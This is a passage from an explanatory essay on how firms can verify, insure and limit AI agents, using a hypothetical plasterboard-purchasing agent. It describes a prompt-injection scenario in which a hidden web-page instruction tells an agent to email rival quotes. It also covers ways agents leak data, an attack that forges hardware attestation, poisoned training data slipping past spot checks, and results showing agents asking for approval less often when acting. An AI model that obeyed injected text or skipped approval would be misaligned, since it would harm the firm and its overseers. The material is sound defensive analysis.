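where s is the share of those losses that the provider has to bear. Suppose a filter costs £300,000 a year and prevents 200 misdirected payments of £5,000, or £1 million in losses. If contracts leave the provider with 10 percent of the losses, the filter saves it only £100,000 and it won't buy it. At 40 percent, it will.

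Business software contracts commonly limit the vendor's liability to the fees a customer has recently paid. If the building firm pays £30 a month and the limit is a year's fees, it can recover only £360 of a £20,000 loss. English courts can strike out such a limit in a company's standard terms if it is unreasonable, but a lawsuit could easily cost more than the loss. A large customer could negotiate for advance notice of model changes, access to logs after an incident, and compensation for specified failures. It makes sense to place each risk on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, so the provider should answer for an unannounced change to the model, and the firm for failing to compare bank details with those on file.

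People outside the contract need liability law. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Cases like this give deployers a reason to demand better terms from their providers.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it, the court presumes a defect, which helps people who can't inspect a model themselves. But the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial loss, so it would not cover the plasterer's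 unpaid rent or the firm's misdirected payment.

A US federal task force is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. Insurance could spread the cost of failures, but some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether because they can't estimate the risk. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to supply some of the figures insurers need.

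### Proof of which model ran

An audit of one model is no use to a customer who is unknowingly using another. Hardware attestation is meant to prevent this. The manufacturer puts a secret key into a chip. When a server starts, the protected system computes a fingerprint h of the software and the weights, a short number that would almost certainly change if a single weight did. The customer sends a random number r, and the chip returns

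signature(h, r)

The customer checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares h with the fingerprint that an auditor recorded. The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old reply. The building firm could then know, without seeing the weights, that its trial on 2,000 invoices still applied to the model in use.

Chips with this ability are already on sale. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7 percent for typical language model requests on Nvidia's H100. Their security is less certain. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could steal attestation keys and forge the proof. A hosted model's provider, or its cloud company, has that physical access.

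A purely mathematical proof needs no trusted chip but takes far more computing. The zkLLM method, which Haochen Sun and colleagues published in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one calculation by a model with 13 billion weights. An agent may need thousands of such calculations to process one invoice.

Proving what a model learned from is harder still. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed "proof of training data". The developer records the training data in order, the code, the random choices and copies of the weights at regular intervals. A verifier picks some intervals, repeats the training from one copy to the next and checks that the result comes out very close to the recorded weights. A cheaper test uses the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read:

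memory of a document = (average penalty on similar unseen text) − (penalty on the document)

This number should be clearly above zero for any document listed in the records as one the model had just trained on. If it is near zero or negative for many of those documents, the records are probably false.

Spot checks keep the cost down. Repeating 1 percent of the training of Olmo 3's reasoning model would cost about $27,500. But if a developer had hidden 250 poisoned documents in one of 1,000 training intervals and the verifier repeated ten intervals, it would have a 99 percent chance of missing them. The verifier also needs the data and the weights, which commercial developers are least willing to share. Choi and colleagues ran their experiments on small models, including a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. The leading developers don't offer such proofs to customers.

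Even a perfect proof of either kind would show only where a model came from or that it was the one running. The proof would still be valid if the model misread the plasterer's "03/04" as 4 March and got the due date wrong.

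## Limiting what the system may do

No inspection or proof can rule out every mistake, so a firm can assume that its agent will sometimes be wrong or deceived, and limit the damage it can do. Shops do this with new cashiers by keeping little cash in the till. The main rule, which computer scientists call "least privilege", is to give a program only the permissions its job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set the rule out in 1975, and it works without any knowledge of a model's training data or weights.

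### A purchasing agent with a small budget

Suppose the building firm has £200,000 in the bank and lets its agent order plasterboard by itself. Using invented figures, the table adds one group of limits at a time and shows the most the firm could lose if the agent spends badly.

| What the firm sets up | Largest loss | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has the bank login | £200,000 | It can send everything to a stranger |
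| It has only a card with a limit of £6,000 a month | £6,000 a month | The card company declines the rest |
| The card also stops at £1,500 per working day, and the bookkeeper reads the log every working morning | £3,000 | The agent can spend one day's limit after she reads the log and the next day's before she reads it again |
| The card also works only with 12 known vendors, for standard goods that they take back for a 20 percent charge | £600 | The firm returns £3,000 of goods |

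These figures hold however badly the model behaves, as long as the card company and the vendors keep to their terms. The bookkeeper separately approves anything that would break the pattern, such as a new vendor or custom-made windows that can't be returned.

As David C advised, ordinary software has to enforce these limits, not the model. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) want the model only to propose actions and separate software to authorise them. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) divides the work further. A planner drafts each action, a policy gate accepts or rejects it, an executor carries out only accepted actions, and an auditor regularly reviews the log.

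Ordinary instructions are too vague for such software. Zhu and Cai point out that "Handle my travel" sets no spending limit and doesn't specify whether the agent may buy a nonrefundable ticket. They propose that each permission specify the resource, the allowed operations, the maximum value, an expiry date and whether the agent may pass the permission on. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero add that irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or sending an email outside the company, need stricter limits than drafting an email.

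The table leaves out losses from things the agent fails to do. If the agent orders no plasterboard and six plasterers stand idle at Mill Road for a day at £200 each, the firm loses £1,200, twice the largest loss from bad spending. Limiting the agent's permissions cannot prevent this, though a bookkeeper who reads the log might notice the missing order in time.

### Two design rules against injected text

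A spending cap doesn't stop an agent from leaking information. Suppose the agent can read rival suppliers' quotes, and one supplier's web page contains a hidden instruction to email the quotes to that supplier. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them blocks the theft. Ways to send data out are easy to overlook, because an agent can leak data by loading an image from an attacker's website or showing the user a link to click.

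Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this weakness. The vendors usually fixed it by blocking the route for sending data out, but they can't do that for users who combine tools from different sources. He distrusts filters that claim to catch 95 percent of attacks because he considers that rate "very much a failing grade" in web security.

His rule is awkward for a purchasing agent, which needs past prices, suppliers' web pages and a way to contact suppliers. The firm could split the job so that the part that reads the web has no access to private data. But the rule covers only data theft. Text on a web page could still lead an agent with no private data to order the wrong plasterboard.

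A more ambitious rule is to keep untrusted text from choosing actions at all. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere built a system on this rule in 2025, called CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. For the plasterboard order, the steps would be:

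1. A planning model reads the bookkeeper's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no web pages. It writes a short program that fetches the 12 vendors' pages, gets a price and delivery date from each, picks the cheapest vendor that can deliver by Friday and places the order.
2. Ordinary software, the interpreter, runs the program and fetches the pages.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads each page and returns the price and date.
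4. The interpreter stores these answers with labels that record where they came from. The planning model never sees them.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the firm's policy. The policy might require, for example, that the address for an order comes from the vendor file and not from a web page.

If a page contains an instruction to email the rival quotes, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but the model can't send email and the program has no step that does. A false price on the page can still win the order. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a similar design, in which untrusted text can supply the details of an action but cannot cause the agent to take it.

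Labels on data can miss some of the ways untrusted content influences a program. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that labels are not enough for every plan unless they also track the program's choices. Suppose a program orders 800 sheets if a page contains a claim that stock is running out, and 400 otherwise. Neither number has a warning label because both come from the trusted program, but the page's content determines which one is used. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to catch this.

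The protection can also fail when several agents work together, even if each uses CaMeL. If one agent puts text from a web page into its request to another, the other treats that text as a trusted instruction. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2 percent succeeded with CaMeL on each agent. None succeeded when the researchers sent instructions and outside data through separate channels.

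CaMeL's security measures prevent the agent from completing some tasks. *Twin Agent* (2026) explains that a plan written before the agent reads anything can't use what the agent discovers later, unless the system allows replanning. For example, if a vendor's page directs buyers to a sister company, the plan has no step for going there. In an experiment in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 17.5 to 2.5 percent, but the agent completed only 27.5 percent of its tasks. With another defence, PromptArmor, 7.5 percent of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90 percent of its tasks.

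All these percentages would fit a test of 40 cases, in which CaMeL would have stopped only two more attacks than PromptArmor. The completion rate may also be unusually low. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe CaMeL's drop in task completion on an earlier benchmark as comparatively modest, and in their own tests of the multi-agent version the drop tended to be smaller with more capable models. A fixed plan would probably do little to limit a purchasing agent that places similar orders every week, but it would suit open-ended research much less.

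### Asking a person first

Firms usually give the remaining decisions to a person, who helps only if she notices the agent's mistakes. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and less than 20 percent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 percent to about 46 percent when the suggestion was wrong.

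The system's explanations don't reliably help people judge its recommendations. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, cited in Lumbroso's *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Lumbroso also cites later research in which people judged better when they had a source they could check. The bookkeeper should therefore see the vendor's page showing the price, not just the agent's explanation of why the offer is good. In another experiment, making people decide before they saw the AI's answer reduced overreliance, although they preferred designs that didn't require this.

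Anthropic's usage data on Claude Code showed that many users stop checking each action. Willison reports that Anthropic has since made "auto mode", in which users no longer approve every action, the default on three of its plans.

A person who receives fewer approval requests can check each one more carefully. A bookkeeper with an hour a day for approvals can spend 18 seconds on each of 200 requests, or 12 minutes on each of five. Kasneci and Kasneci would automate low-risk actions, require a person's confirmation for medium-risk ones, and require independent verification for high-risk ones. For a change to a vendor's bank details, independent verification could mean calling the vendor on the number already on file.

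Zhu and Cai observe that people who approve a general plan can't catch a wrong figure in a later step, but if they are shown every step, they may miss the one that matters.

### Whether a model knows when to ask

The bookkeeper would have less to read if the agent could tell which actions need her approval. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios. Each scenario gave an instruction, some context and a proposed action, and the model chose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. Three computer science students labelled the same scenarios.

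The scenarios included 48 matched pairs, each meant to differ in one feature. In one pair, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the agent can move a picture to the Trash, which keeps it for 30 days, or delete it permanently. A model that can identify when to ask should be less likely to delete the picture permanently.

Pochampally then wrote a three-line rule that looked only for certain words and phrases. It agreed with the students on 69.1 percent of the scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, while the models responded to the difference in 22 to 34. A system can therefore score high by reacting to vocabulary without understanding the situation. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students more often than any other model, yet it was just as willing to act when the stakes were higher.

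The answers also depended on the form of the question. Across five equivalent formats, the share of cases in which one model chose to act varied by up to 52.5 percentage points. When the models had to do the tasks with simulated tools, all ten asked the user less often than they had when judging proposed actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went from asking in 47.5 percent of cases to asking in 4.2 percent. Pochampally can't say why, because the agents also had to work out the action themselves and nobody mentioned permission. A vendor that tests only a model's judgement may therefore overstate how often its agent will ask.

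The students' answers are a weak standard of correctness, since the students split two to one on 70 scenarios. More than half of the pairs about stakes or reversibility also changed something else. The results with written rules are clearer. Three models that received an explicit policy scored between 97.3 and 100 percent, and all six of their errors with ordinary written policies were unnecessary questions. So "ask before ordering from a new vendor" is a much better instruction than "ask when it matters". The firm should still have software enforce its most important rules, because these tests did not include an attacker trying to persuade the model to break them.

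### Two criteria for delegation

Zhu and Cai's "justified delegation" also limits an agent's power to the largest class of tasks for which it can be shown to be adequately competent, stay within its authority and recover safely from failures. The purchasing agent could meet this test for standard goods from known vendors, but not for made-to-measure windows. A more capable model may warrant less authority if its actions are harder to check. The criterion leaves each firm to decide what counts as "adequate", so two careful firms could set different limits.

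Lumbroso proposes that the record of every consequential decision include the condition under which it would have gone otherwise, in a form that a third party can test. The record also lists the options, the recommendation, the reason and the confidence. For example, the agent might write that it chose a vendor at £6.90 a sheet over one at £6.40 because the cheaper vendor couldn't deliver until Monday, and that it would have chosen the cheaper one if it could deliver by Friday.

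To test whether the record explains the agent's choice, someone who sees only the record predicts what the agent would do if the cheaper vendor could deliver by Friday, and what it would do if only that vendor's logo changed. A tester then reruns the original request on the same version of the model, with and without each change, but doesn't show it the record. The agent should switch vendors when the delivery date changes, but not when the logo does. If the date makes no difference, the agent may have invented its reason, or it may have had another good one as well. If the logo matters, the record probably omits something that influenced the choice, or the model is erratic. Repeated runs can help show which.

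Lumbroso uses Virginia to illustrate the need for such records. Judges there saw a recommendation for alternative punishment based on a risk score. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24 percent longer than white defendants with the same score. Judges did not have to give reasons for accepting or ignoring the recommendation within the guidelines, so only a later statistical study revealed the pattern. Lumbroso acknowledges that the study doesn't show that written reasons would have reduced the gap.

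His positive examples come mostly from his own projects, with no comparison group. Even when a condition correctly predicts the agent's behaviour, that doesn't show that the agent chose well. For example, an agent could truthfully state that it always prefers one vendor, and the firm would still have to decide whether the agent should prefer that vendor.

### Where limits fail

A spending cap limits the price of an order but not the harm the order causes, which can be far greater. If the agent orders standard plasterboard when Mill Road needs the fire-resistant kind, the order may cost £1,400 and the vendor would take the boards back. Once the plasterers have fitted and painted them, people may not notice the mistake until there is a fire. The firm needs somebody to compare the fire rating with the architect's drawings before the boards go up, even though the order is within the agent's limits.

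Small permissions can also add up. An agent that may place orders of up to £500 without approval can spend £1,500 in a day by placing three. If a firm's 12 agents can each lose £3,000, and one hidden message deceives them all because they use the same model, the firm could lose £36,000. Agents can also combine their permissions. If one may add vendors and another may pay any vendor on the list, together they can pay a stranger, which neither could do alone. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* warns that separate roles lose their value when agents can route approvals through one another. Zhu and Cai's criterion therefore has to cover all of a firm's agents together, since the firm might survive a failure in purchasing or in payroll but not both in the same week.

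Competition pushes firms to loosen the limits. A firm whose agent orders without waiting for approval may get the last cheap pallet before its rivals do and employ fewer office staff. Tomašev and colleagues note that rigorous monitoring can make an AI system more expensive than a person for high-consequence work. That gives firms a reason to either keep the person or cut the monitoring.

A good record can make a wider limit look safer than it is. Suppose an agent places 60 orders a quarter and makes a serious mistake in 1 of every 1,000 orders on average, and the firm doubles the agent's £1,500 daily limit after every quarter without one. The agent has a 62 percent chance of completing eight quarters without a serious mistake, and the limit would then be £384,000, more than the firm has in the bank. Those 480 clean orders would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that serious mistakes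 occur in fewer than about 1 in 160 orders like those it has already placed. Permissions that expire would make the firm reconsider the limit each time, but they can't stop it from renewing a limit that exceeds what it can afford to lose.
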